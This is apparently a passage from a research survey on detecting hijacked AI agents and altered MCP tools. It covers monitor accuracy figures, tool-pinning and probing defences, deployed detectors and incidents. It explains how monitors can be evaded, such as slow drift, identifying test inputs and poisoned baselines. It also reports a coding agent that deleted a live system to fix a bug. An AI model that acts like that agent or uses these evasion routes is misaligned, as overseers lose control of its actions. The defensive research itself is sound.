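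*Divergent Paths* (2026) supports the general finding, though it did not study attacks. It trained a model to predict from an agent's trace whether the agent would complete its task. On benchmarks missing from the training data, this predictor's AUROC was no better than before training, however many other benchmarks the training data included. Changing the agent's model lowered AUROC less. The average AUROC on an unfamiliar model was 0.795 after training on traces from one model and 0.835 after training on traces from two, compared with about 0.86 on familiar models. If attack detectors behave similarly, replacing an agent's model may be easier to prepare for than giving the agent new kinds of work.

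### A monitor that needs no training

AlignmentCheck had an AUROC of 0.930 on the same AgentDojo runs with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It doesn't read tool outputs, so it can't rely on the fixed phrases. The result fits the idea that checking actions against the request is closer to the real problem than recognising familiar patterns, although the study wasn't designed to prove this. Both scores may be somewhat too high, because Meta had already evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it there.

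A good ranking did not always lead to usable alerts. With Llama, AlignmentCheck's own decision rule caught 90% of the hijacked runs and flagged 17.3% of the harmless ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.096, so about nine in ten alerts would be false. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 88.3% and flagged 3.8%, which would give a precision of 0.320 at the same attack rate. The 95% interval for that precision is wide, from 0.203 to 0.591, because the rule flagged only about 15 of the 392 harmless runs. Claude sometimes refused to answer, and the team kept AlignmentCheck's default of counting each refusal as a flag. Without the refusals, the false-positive rate would be 2.8%.

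On AgentDrift, the better model, Claude, flagged more of the harmless runs than Llama did (31.3% against 22.1%). Llama may have had an advantage because a model of the same family generated the data. A team could therefore not have predicted from one benchmark how many false alarms either version would raise on the other benchmark.

Claude was better at distinguishing failed attacks from successful hijacks. It flagged 6.3% of 4,987 AgentDojo runs in which the attack failed, compared with 21.2% for Llama and 30.8% for the word detector trained on AgentDojo.

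In one respect, the AlignmentCheck results are the most credible part of the study, because the team recorded its predictions before making any calls to the monitor. Most of the other analyses repeat earlier versions whose approximate results the team already knew. One of the recorded predictions was that precision would be clearly below 0.5 with either model on both benchmarks, and it was wrong for Claude on AgentDojo.

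### Tasks that change along the way

An agent may also need tools that nobody could have predicted from the user's request. Suppose a user asks for a refund on an order, and the shop's website requires a one-time password that it has sent by email. The agent then has to open the mailbox, although the user never mentioned email. A defence that limits the agent to tools chosen in advance would block this step.

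Li and colleagues built AgentDyn around such tasks. They estimate that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, while all 60 of theirs do. Their tasks are also longer, averaging 7.1 steps and 33 available tools, compared with 3.5 and 20 in AgentDojo. Combining the tasks with attacker goals gives 560 attack cases. The table shows results for a GPT-4o agent with seven of the ten defences tested.

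| Defence | Approach | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool outputs as untrusted | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Drops outputs that a classifier flags | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Drops outputs that a classifier flags | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
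| Tool Filter | Removes tools that the request doesn't seem to need | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the run | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan and checks departures from it | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

CaMeL completed no tasks because its program can't change once the run has started. Progent can adjust its permissions, but it made mistakes with so many tools, and over a long run the mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool. Prompt Guard 2 did no harm when there was no attack. Under attack, it threw away whole tool outputs, including the information the agent needed, and still let more than a quarter of the attacks through.

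Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so the team instructed them to finish without asking. This makes the test less realistic, because asking the user might be a sensible response to an unexpected step in a real deployment.

The attacks were also weak against newer models. Without any defence, only 0.9% succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 72% of the tasks. Adding DRIFT reduced successful attacks to 0.2% and completed tasks to 28%. On this test, the defence did far more harm than good, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that research on attacks has fallen behind, so the result could be different with a stronger attack.

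Like AgentWatcher, *Kairos* (2026) did better on AgentDyn than earlier defences. It enforces security rules at the boundary between the agent and the system it acts on, and it reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%. Without an attack, the defended agent completed 51.7% of the tasks, one task fewer than the undefended agent. Under attack, it completed 37.1%, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent, so an attacker who can't hijack the agent may still be able to stop it from finishing its work.

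## Experiments on detecting that a tool or instruction file has changed

None of the detectors in those experiments checks whether a tool still does what it did when the user approved it. The tool's owner can later change its description, behaviour or both, as in a rug pull. Shen and colleagues add that the change can come from the address where the tool runs or from software it depends on, and that MCP clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. Several controls look for the change itself. They don't need recorded attacks, but each compares the current version with an earlier one that someone has to trust.

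### Storing a hash of the description

In the simplest control, the client stores a hash of a tool's description when the user approves the tool. Each time the server sends its list of tools, the client computes the hash again. If the hashes differ, the client blocks the tool until the user approves the new description.

Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced an open-source scanner with an early form of change detection called tool pinning. The scanner contacts the user's MCP servers, hashes their tool descriptions and reports any that have changed. It checks only when the user runs it, so an agent could use an altered tool for weeks before the next scan.

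A server sends a tool's input format as well as its description. Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, had a tool that accepted a command and a time limit. The next release added an optional argument for choosing the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, but a rule written to block dangerous commands in one shell might not block them in another. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) give this example in *SchemaCaps*. They surveyed eight clients and scanners and found none that requests approval again when a tool's input format changes to accept more inputs, though they could not determine this for two of the eight.

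Asking again interrupts the user. The team counted how often each rule would have done this by comparing 565 pairs of successive releases from 39 server packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026.

| When the client asks for approval again | Requests |
|---|---|
| Any part of the tool's definition changes | 2,004 |
| The input format changes | 1,197 |
| The input format accepts something new (the SchemaCaps rule) | 645 |
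| The input format rejects calls that used to work | 617 |

With full pinning, the official servers would have caused about one approval request for every three updates, and the popular third-party servers about eight per update. In its own review, the team found at least 76 changes that kept old calls working but added or widened an argument that affects what a tool acts on, where data goes or how a command runs. A user would want to know about these changes, even though they were not necessarily malicious. Under full pinning they would be mixed in with about 26 times as many requests, and most people would probably start approving without reading. The rule in the last row produces the fewest requests but misses all 76 changes.

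The SchemaCaps rule keeps an approval only if the new input format allows no value that the old one excluded. It roughly halves the number of approval requests compared with pinning the input format, but it ignores descriptions. It would therefore miss a malicious instruction added to a description, and a client would have to check that text separately. The sample favours heavily downloaded packages that run on the user's machine, so the counts don't apply to servers in general.

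### Signed and versioned definitions

A matching hash shows that the text is the same as before, but not who wrote it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP that addresses this. The provider collects a tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions in one definition, and signs it with a private cryptographic key. The client then does the following:

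1. It checks the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
2. If the tool or the version number is new, it asks the user for approval.
3. If the version number is familiar, it compares the definition's hash with the stored one and asks again if they differ.
4. It stores the version, the hash and the permissions that the user approved.

An impostor can copy a well-known provider's description word for word, but can't produce that provider's signature without stealing the key. Plain hash pinning doesn't protect against such impostors at the first approval. ETDI also lets the definition include a hash of the API contract, which formally describes the requests and responses of the service behind the tool. If the service gains a new parameter, the hash changes and the user has to approve a new version, even if the tool's own text hasn't changed.

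None of this detects a change to a tool's code that leaves its definition the same. Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper tool whose provider changes it to search the user's documents for financial files and upload them, while keeping the old version number. They require providers to declare a new version whenever a tool's functionality changes, but here the provider is the attacker. If the provider doesn't declare one, the signature is still valid, the hashes still match, and the client won't prompt the user.

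The permissions may still limit the damage an altered tool can do, although they don't detect the alteration. If the host application enforces them, a wallpaper tool without permission to read documents can't read any, even if its code changes. They do little about a mail tool, which needs access to mail to do its job. The paper presents a design and demonstration code but reports no test of how many altered tools the system would catch.

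### Recording a tool's answers

Software can detect some changes in behaviour by repeating earlier queries to a tool and comparing the answers. In one test, *ProbeID* used this method to pick each genuine tool out from four impostors that copied its description but returned altered values or left out a field. Comparing answers identified the genuine tool 95.2% of the time. Using a hash of the definition did so 20.2% of the time, barely better than random choice at 19.0%. The simulated changes were easy to detect, though, since a rule that used only the type and length of each answer reached 92.7%.

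For a single tool, say one that converts units, the method works as follows:

1. While the tool is trusted, ProbeID generates up to 512 valid inputs from its input format and records the answers.
2. It cleans up the answers. It drops fields that change on every call, such as timestamps and request numbers, puts the remaining fields in a fixed order and rounds decimals.
3. At a later check, it sends the tool m of the recorded inputs, chosen secretly and at random, and cleans up the new answers in the same way.
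4. It gives each new answer a distance from the recorded one, between 0 and 1. If one of five fields differs, the distance is 0.2. A stricter version counts any difference at all as 1.
5. It averages the distances and refuses the tool if the average is above a threshold.

The threshold is

$$s+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here s is the average distance between two sets of answers from the trusted tool, which allows for its ordinary variation, and δ is the accepted error rate. For a tool that always gives the same answers, the threshold is 0.06 with 512 inputs and a 5% error rate. A replacement that gets one field in five wrong every time has an average distance of 0.2, so ProbeID rejects it.

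When several tools have the same description, ProbeID compares each with the record and selects the nearest. It abstains if the nearest is too far from the record, or if the two nearest are too close to each other to separate. The caller can then ask a person.

The paper also proves how many test inputs this selection needs. Suppose there are N candidates including the genuine tool, and the expected distance of every wrong candidate exceeds the genuine tool's by at least γ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any of the N measured averages is off by γ/2 or more is at most 2N·exp(−mγ²/2). If none is, the genuine tool stays nearest. Requiring that chance to be below δ gives

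$$m > \frac{2}{\gamma^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

The number of inputs ProbeID needs grows slowly with the number of candidates, but is proportional to the inverse square of the difference between them. With ten candidates, a difference of 0.2 and a 5% error rate, it needs 300 inputs. It would need 415 with a hundred candidates, or about 1,200 with ten candidates and a difference of 0.1.

The proof assumes that the inputs are random and that one answer doesn't affect the next, so it doesn't cover tools that keep state between calls. It also measures γ only on the test inputs. If a replacement behaves correctly on all of those and wrongly elsewhere, γ is zero and no number of test inputs will reveal the change.

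### What ProbeID caught in an agent

The team then tested ProbeID with an agent based on the open model Qwen2.5-32B, using 16 tasks in mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculators and scientific computing. They replaced the genuine servers with altered ones that had identical descriptions. They also sent each of the agent's calls to the genuine server to find out which answers were wrong.

Without ProbeID, the altered tools gave wrong answers to 93 of the 1,476 calls that the team could compare, affecting 15 of the 16 tasks. With ProbeID, they gave wrong answers to 20 of 1,159 calls, affecting 9 tasks, and ProbeID refused another 102 calls. It refused none of the genuine tools in 269 checks. The benchmark's own scoring counted every task as a success, with or without the altered tools.

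All the remaining errors came from two tools. One calculates the determinant of a matrix that the agent has stored under a name. ProbeID's test inputs used names that didn't exist, so the genuine and altered versions gave the same error message. The other tool converts batches of values, and ProbeID could generate only seven different inputs for it, none of which reached the altered part. Someone who knew these tools could probably write better test inputs by hand, but this would have to be done for every new tool.

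These checks used about 500 calls each. The stricter comparison, which counts any difference as 1, did about as well with at most 32 calls per check, leaving 22 wrong answers in 8 tasks. It suits tools that always give the same answer, but it can fail completely on tools whose answers vary. One test tool returned a timestamp that the clean-up step didn't recognise, so every answer differed from the record and the threshold rose high enough to accept any replacement.

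### Eleven weeks with real tools

The team also repeated its test calls to 59 read-only tools on 16 public servers for eleven weeks, keeping the recorded server versions fixed. Seven of the tools changed their answers by more than their usual variation. These are the same seven that had changed after 22 days, and their causes differ:

- Three weather tools returned new weather.
- An AWS tool that recommends documentation moved steadily away from its original answers, from a distance of 0.10 after one day to 1.00 after 55. Two other tools on the same server didn't change at all.
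- Three tools changed when the team reinstalled their servers at the same versions. The servers depended on a library whose version was not fixed, and the new copy worded its error messages differently.

The team found no evidence of malice in any of these. The results show that what a server's tools return can change even when its version is fixed, and that ProbeID would be hard to run on ordinary servers. The stricter comparison, applied to the final answers with up to 32 calls per tool, refused only three of the seven. Three of the four it missed had a single test input, for which the threshold is 1.36, higher than any possible distance. Ten of the 35 tools that always gave the same answers returned an error on every test call, so their stability reveals little about what they normally do.

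### Updates, side effects and slow services

ProbeID detects legitimate updates as well as malicious ones. A separate study simulated both kinds of update on 38 tools. ProbeID accepted updates that changed only the formatting of answers, because its clean-up step removes formatting differences. It rejected all 16 tools whose answers changed because of reworded error messages, and five of seven local tools that gained an extra field. After each rejection, someone would have to decide whether the update was acceptable and record new answers.

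A higher threshold would reduce this work but miss more bad replacements. When a replacement gave wrong values on one input in 20, ProbeID accepted it for 14 of 22 local tools. A stricter threshold, which the team added after seeing these results, caught all 14 but also rejected every legitimate update that changed an answer. No threshold avoids this trade-off, because a legitimate update and a malicious one can change the same number of answers.

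Checking can also be slow. A full check took less than a second for a local tool but about four minutes for a weather service. Tools that act on the world are even harder to check because the check itself could have real effects, such as sending 300 emails. The team tested tools that write data by running them in isolated copies that it reset each time, but an operator can't do this with someone else's live service.

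Like the detectors that read traces, ProbeID can't catch a tool that returns the usual answers while secretly copying data to a third party.

Keeping the test inputs secret also matters, because a server that can identify them can answer those correctly and misbehave on the rest. Choosing a random sample makes this harder, but the agent study used all of a tool's recorded inputs at every check, so a server could log the full set during one check.

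### A baseline learned within each session

SHIELD, a defence that Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *TrustShiftProbe*, developed, makes no test calls. It sits between the agent and a server and builds its baseline from the server's first responses in a session, on the assumption that these are honest. It then compares later responses with them in three tiers, starting with the cheapest:

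- Structure: it flags suspicious field names, results that are suddenly empty, and missing values in fields that were always filled before. This takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.
- Statistics: it flags numbers far outside the earlier range, fields that appear or disappear, unusual numbers of records and irregular times.
- Meaning: a language model reads the response alongside an earlier one, the task and the item that the agent asked about, and judges whether the response is plausible.

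If a flag is serious enough, SHIELD blocks the response and sends the agent an error message instead.

The team tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 360 tasks in which a server returned genuine data at first and manipulated data later. In the main results, which rely on flags from the first two tiers, mean attack success fell from 69.5% to 42.7%. The drop was much larger for browser tasks (70.6% to 26.8%) than for managing code repositories (70.0% to 64.7%). The team attributes this difference to large repository responses with many fields, which make the baseline noisy and manipulation harder to detect.

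SHIELD offers little protection against some attacks. When a server returned real data about the wrong company or repository, attack success fell only from 90.6% to 74.0%, because the data was complete and internally consistent. When a server withheld data, SHIELD could detect the empty result but had no other source for the missing information, so almost all of these attacks still succeeded in the sense that the user didn't get a correct answer. Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that an agent that stops quickly and gives a clear reason is at least better than one that keeps trying.

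SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest responses on average, ranging from 1.0% to 15.5% across types of attack. If errors are independent, a session with ten honest responses has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, which would make SHIELD hard to leave switched on, although the team calls the error rate low. Its overall accuracy in classifying responses was 66.2%. The published tests include no honest server that updates a tool partway through a session, so the false-alarm rate for that case is unknown.

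SHIELD builds a new baseline each session, so its baseline never becomes months out of date, but it can't detect changes made between sessions. If a tool's owner alters the tool overnight, the altered responses become the next morning's baseline. An attack in the first few calls would also become part of the baseline, and a server that changes its answers slowly enough could stay under the thresholds.

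### Scoring edits to skill files

Hashing works poorly for skill files because, as Huang and colleagues found, people edit actively maintained ones so often that a hash check would raise alarms all the time. It would be more useful to know in which direction an edit shifts the agent's behaviour. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) measures this for one trait, the tendency to seek sensitive data.

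Their method uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector of 4,096 numbers. It embeds the skill file before and after the edit, scales both vectors to length 1, and subtracts the first from the second. It then scales the difference to length 1 as well, giving a vector d. The score is

$$w\cdot d+b$$

where w is a learned direction that stands for the trait and b is a constant. To learn them, the team fitted a linear regression to edits with labels from −1 (much less data-seeking) to +1 (much more).

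Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the file's vector changes from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6). The difference is (−0.2, 0.6), which becomes about (−0.32, 0.95) after scaling to length 1. If w is (0.1, 0.3) and b is zero, the score is about 0.25, so the edit makes the skill more data-seeking. Subtracting the old vector removes most of what the edit left unchanged, so a long, harmless file doesn't hide one new paragraph about passwords.

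The team started from 63 public skills and wrote 68 edits that clearly increased or decreased the trait. One edit added instructions to an automation skill to extract and store any passwords visible in screen recordings. They scored each edit with a model fitted to the other 67. The score had the correct sign for 62 of the 68 edits (91.2%), and the six wrong scores were all close to zero.

Signature rules, which looked for words such as "send" near words such as "credentials", got 63.2% right and matched nothing in 14 of the edits. GPT-5.4 got all 68 right. Leshin and colleagues recommend a model like GPT-5.4 when a serious decision depends on the result. They recommend their own method for frequent checks across many agents, because it is fast and always gives the same score for the same edit.

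The 91.2% figure is of little use for estimating how many false alarms the method would raise, because every edit in the test was written to move the trait one way or the other. Most real edits have nothing to do with sensitive data and would need to score near zero. The test also covered only one trait and included no edits worded to avoid detection. When the team ran the system on its own engineering assistant, the highest score went to a skill that had gained functions for remote login and for setting up virtual machines. This was a sensible change to flag, though it was a new capability rather than an attack.

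### What each control takes on trust

| Control | Stored version | What someone has to trust | A change it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash pinning | The description at approval | That the approved text was harmless | New code behind the same text |
| ETDI | The signed definition | The provider and the safety of its key | New code behind the same definition |
| ProbeID | Recorded answers | That the tool was genuine when it gave them | Harm that doesn't affect those answers |
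| SHIELD | The first responses in a session | That the server starts honestly | A change between sessions |
| Trait scores | The previous skill file | The first version and the embedding model | Harm unrelated to the learned trait |

The most important assumption behind these methods is that the first recorded version was clean. If a description contained a hidden instruction when the user approved it, pinning treats that instruction as approved and flags its removal as a change. ETDI's signature identifies who wrote a definition but doesn't show that the tool is safe. If ProbeID recorded its reference answers from a compromised tool, it would accept that tool and could reject the repaired one. A skill that was malicious from the start gets no bad score as long as later edits are harmless, so Leshin and colleagues recommend that a person review the first version.

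Some checks can support that first decision. Invariant Labs built MCP-Scan to search tool descriptions for malicious instructions as well as hash them, and a language model could read a new skill file in full. Neither check would find malicious code on a remote server that outsiders cannot inspect.

Starting with a clean version is also not enough. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recount that the postmark-mcp mail package had fifteen clean versions before an update began leaking messages. Each accepted update becomes the new reference and needs the same trust as the first. ProbeID took 76,174 calls to record the answers of the 77 tools in the agent study. Software can make those calls, but someone still has to judge whether the new answers are right. An operator who re-records automatically after each refusal would make a malicious replacement the trusted version.

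## What deployed systems, incidents and practitioners report

A company that runs a detector on live agents can count and investigate its alerts, but it usually can't count the attacks that raised none, because live attacks aren't labelled in advance as they are in a benchmark. Its figures are therefore good evidence about workload but poor evidence about recall. Their advantage is that they come from real users and from tools that change for ordinary reasons.

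### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

In September 2026 Google had a service called Agent Anomaly Detection in private preview. It audits agents that run on Google's cloud platform. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, the service reads logs and traces separately from the running agent. This adds no delay, but it also means the service can't block the call it is analysing. It works in three layers:

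1. Statistical models and small machine-learning models scan all traffic and pick out unusual sessions.
2. A language model examines those sessions, gives a verdict and explains it in plain language.
3. A more detailed analysis goes through the individual tool calls and their arguments.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, gives the example of an inventory agent with a tool called list_inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly from different starting points until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. The calls may produce no errors and violate no explicit policy, so a rule that checks one call at a time would probably allow them all. The session as a whole is still unusual, and the language model would then have to determine whether the user is checking stock or copying the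 catalogue.

Google uses layers to balance speed, cost and coverage, and the layers also affect accuracy. Suppose the first layer selects 80% of hijacked sessions and 2% of harmless ones, and the language model then flags 90% of the selected hijacks and 5% of the selected harmless sessions. Together, the two layers catch 72% of hijacks (0.8 × 0.9) and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless sessions (0.02 × 0.05). If one session in 1,000 is a hijack, about 42% of the alerts are real, compared with about 4% if the first layer were used alone.

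A fifth of hijacks never reach the language model, so it can't catch them, however good it is. The email assistant's hijacking could easily be among them if the assistant often forwards files for legitimate reasons.

A new tool would probably affect the first layer most. Sessions that use it would look unusual, so more of them would go to the language model, which could clear them if the tool's purpose was obvious. An update would then mostly cost money. This is a guess from the design, because Google Cloud's overview doesn't explain how the first layer adjusts when a developer adds a tool or changes the model. It also doesn't include recall, a false-positive rate or the number of alerts.

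Google's findings can include a confidence score from 0 to 1, which Google Cloud's reference documentation defines as the likelihood that a session contains a true anomaly. A high score does not necessarily indicate an attack, because the service checks for endless loops, runaway use of computing resources and agents that abandon their assigned role, as well as indirect prompt injection.

Google is also working on a way for customers to write their own detectors, partly in ordinary language, and check their accuracy on past traffic. Customers could then measure accuracy for their own agents, if they know which past sessions were attacks. But traffic from before a tool was added contains no calls to it, so customers would learn little about how well the detectors work on the updated agent.

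### 1.8 million prompts a day at Salesforce

Salesforce has reported figures from a pilot detector on Agentforce, its platform for building and running agents. The figures come from *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026), a conference talk preserved in a written summary. The detector covers 55,000 customer organisations, where more than 12,000 agents are active on a given day and receive about 1.8 million prompts. It produces fewer than 30 alerts a day that need investigation.

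Salesforce treats prompts as its customers' data and does not inspect them, so its detector cannot check an agent's actions against the user's request. The detector compares each session with baselines for the user, the agent and the organisation, using measurements such as how often the agent queries the database, what share of the data it retrieves, and how rarely agents normally access the fields involved. It then calculates how many standard deviations each measurement is from a rolling average, much as Denning proposed in 1987, and ranks sessions by their combined deviations.

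According to the talk, an agent's own baseline produces substantially fewer false alarms than a user's because agents behave more predictably than people, but the summary gives no figures. The claim fits Dang's advice to use Praetor for agents with one narrow role, though it may not hold for an open-ended assistant.

The team expected attackers to need complicated database queries, so they built a score for query complexity. But the agents write the queries themselves, so the score mostly reflected the agent's design. Simple counts of calls and of access to sensitive data worked better. The team also chose a simple distance-based method over a possibly more accurate one, so that a second language model could explain each alert correctly to an investigator.

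Thirty alerts among 1.8 million prompts is one per 60,000. Even if every alert were false, the false-alarm rate would be far lower than any detector achieved in the laboratory tests, although this detector scores sessions, which may contain several prompts. But a team can get almost any number of alerts by moving the threshold, and the speakers described tuning the detector to produce the number they wanted.

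The number of missed attacks depends on the attack rate, which nobody knows. If one prompt in 100,000 belonged to an attack, there would be 18 attack prompts a day, and 30 alerts could cover them all. If it were one in 1,000, there would be 1,800, and 30 alerts could cover fewer than 2% of them unless many fell in the same session. The figures also don't show how many alerts were correct, and the team was still building a way to record that.

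The detector raises many false alarms about a new agent for about the first 14 days, while it builds a baseline. Rittinghouse and Huang advise teams to warn analysts about this period, since analysts who get many false alarms on the first day may stop trusting the system. The summary doesn't cover what happens when an existing agent gains a tool or gets a new model. Measurements such as the share of data retrieved don't depend on tool names, so they may stay fairly reliable after an update. A new tool that reads fields the agent has never read before would probably raise the agent's score. If every major change restarted the 14-day period, an agent that changed monthly would spend nearly half its time in that period.

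The pilot scores sessions in batches, with a delay of 12 to 24 hours, so it can help investigate a data theft but not prevent one. Salesforce plans to score sessions as they run and automatically shut down extreme ones, but only after its own staff have attacked the agents in an exercise and the team has tuned the detector on those attacks. The exercise should also provide some labelled attacks for a first estimate of recall, at least for the kinds of attack the staff think of.

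According to the talk, Salesforce's early logs recorded what had happened but not which user or agent had caused it. Without that link, nobody could build a separate baseline for each agent or tell a busy user from a compromised agent.

### Absorbing a new tool or raising an alert

Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends choosing measurements to suit each agent, such as outgoing email for a customer-support agent or commands run for a coding agent. AWS says its monitoring service then sets baselines that adapt to normal variation, which reduces false alarms compared with fixed limits. If an agent gains a mail tool and starts sending more email, the baseline should rise to match, probably without anyone having to approve the change. But an attacker who increased the volume slowly could also raise the baseline.

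Exabeam, which sells behavioural detection, lists an agent's first use of a tool as a reason for an alert, along with a model version that doesn't match the approved one. Updates therefore raise alerts by design, and someone has to match each alert to a planned change. This is safer when updates are rare and the security team knows about them in advance. If an agent's users add tools every week, most of the alerts would be for routine work.

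### postmark-mcp

The postmark-mcp package let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. In September 2025 its developer released version 1.0.16, which added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an outside address.

The case is known for the fifteen clean versions that preceded the malicious one, but these covered only about two days. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version, 1.0.16, on 17 September. Koi, the security company that found the malicious code, nevertheless presents the case as a warning that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. The package was also an impostor from the start. Postmark had no involvement with it and had not published its own server on npm, the package manager that distributed it.

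Koi's automated scanner, which looks for suspicious changes in software packages, flagged version 1.0.16, and the company's researchers then read the code. Koi says the scanner caught the change as soon as it appeared, but gives no date. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, dates from 26 September, so the discovery took nine days at most. The account from Koi, which sells the scanner, is good evidence that the scanner caught this package, but it does not show how many harmless updates the scanner flags or how many malicious ones it misses.

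None of these accounts credits a detector that monitors agents. Such a detector would have had almost no evidence of the theft, because the copying took place inside the tool and the agent's trace looked normal. According to Koi, nothing else changed in that release, so a stored hash of the tool's description would still have matched. The extra recipient did appear in email logs, where Koi told users to look, so a monitor on outgoing mail could have caught the theft.

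There was also very little time to record a clean baseline. Anyone who installed the newest version after 17 September would have recorded only compromised behaviour and stored it as normal. The package was publicly listed as malware 11 days after it was uploaded, which is less than the 14 days Salesforce allows for a new agent's baseline to settle.

It is unclear how much email the developer collected. Koi's figures imply 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. They assume that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and that each of these 300 was a separate organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Only the download count was measured, and one organisation can easily account for several downloads. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. After Koi contacted the developer, they deleted the package from npm without replying, which stopped new installations but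 left existing copies running.

### MCPoison

The second case, MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136), is a flaw in some code editors with a built-in agent that can use MCP tools. These editors ask the user to approve a tool's configuration before its first use. According to Rostamzadeh and colleagues, the agents kept accepting an approved configuration after someone had changed the program it would run. Unlike the change to postmark-mcp, this change was in the tool's own definition, so a hash stored at approval would have revealed it.

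Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite MCPoison as a demonstrated weakness but describe no attack that used it. The case therefore provides no hijacked session by which to judge a behavioural detector, and no evidence of how often attackers exploit approvals in this way.

Two known cases can't show how common such changes are, because a tool that turned malicious without anyone noticing would be missing from any list of incidents. The cases are also weak evidence against behavioural detectors in general. For postmark-mcp, nobody has reported whether any affected users were running one.

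### What security teams think of their own baselines

Mandiant (2026), Google's security consulting business, urges security teams to shift towards real-time behavioural data because of the risks from agents. Many teams seem to share this aim but doubt they can achieve it. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of security professionals by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural detection. Asked where their organisations would invest most in behavioural monitoring over the next two years, 43% chose AI agents, over three times the share for the next most common answer.

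Nearly half of the respondents said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for normal agent behaviour. About two in five said they were very or extremely effective, and few gave a rating in between. This split may exist because only about half said their organisations kept baselines for agents at all, and those without one could hardly rate themselves as effective. If everyone who gave a high rating was in the half with baselines, roughly four in five of that half think their baselines work well.

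The respondents were rating their own organisations, and a team can believe its baseline works because it has never learned of an attack that the baseline missed. The answers are also hard to reconcile. About 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities, such as agents and service accounts, than from people. Yet 76.2% kept baselines for people's sign-ins, and only about half kept them for agents, service accounts or connections between applications. Abnormal AI benefits if companies worry about this gap, though that doesn't make the answers wrong.

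One respondent, the security chief of a software company, described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team may have a record of the network traffic from such activity but be unable to tell which agent produced it, particularly if another process created the agent for a single job. Salesforce had this problem with its early logs. A team has to identify the agent before it can check for drift, and even then an agent that exists for 30 seconds has no past behaviour to compare with, so a baseline would have to cover all agents of the same kind.

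A healthcare security leader gave the example of an authorised user who might open the organisation's systems several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. A detector that treats a return after a long absence as suspicious would flag this user, who was just doing their job. Agents that do infrequent work pose the same problem.

### What fourteen experts considered reliable

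For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, digital investigations and AI safety about how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. This problem is broader than prompt injection, but many of the proposed signs would appear in the same traces.

The specialists considered timing an unreliable behavioural sign because distinctive patterns, such as working for days without a break or posting faster than a person could, are easy to imitate. They were more divided about signs in how an agent makes decisions. They had most confidence in signs in what an agent produces, particularly doing far more than the task requires and using very sophisticated methods for a trivial goal.

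Both of these compare the agent's work with its task rather than its past behaviour. In Google's inventory example, retrieving the whole catalogue is excessive if the user wanted one page but reasonable for a full stock check, regardless of what the agent did last month. The interviews therefore give limited support to checking actions against the request. They reflect the judgements of 14 people, and Bollinger and colleagues note that nobody has validated their framework against real incidents because there are no confirmed ones.

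They do describe one failure without an attacker. By their account, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025, chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, and caused a 13-hour outage. A monitor that compared the deletion with the request might well have flagged it, but the incident involved no injected instructions for a detector trained only on those to find.

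Bollinger and colleagues also found that people supervise agents less carefully as the agents prove useful. Operators review results less critically, lose track of what the agent has done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. This matters for every method that relies on a person to approve changes. A reviewer who checks new sequences for Praetor or approves a reworded tool description will probably be least careful with the agents that have worked well the longest.
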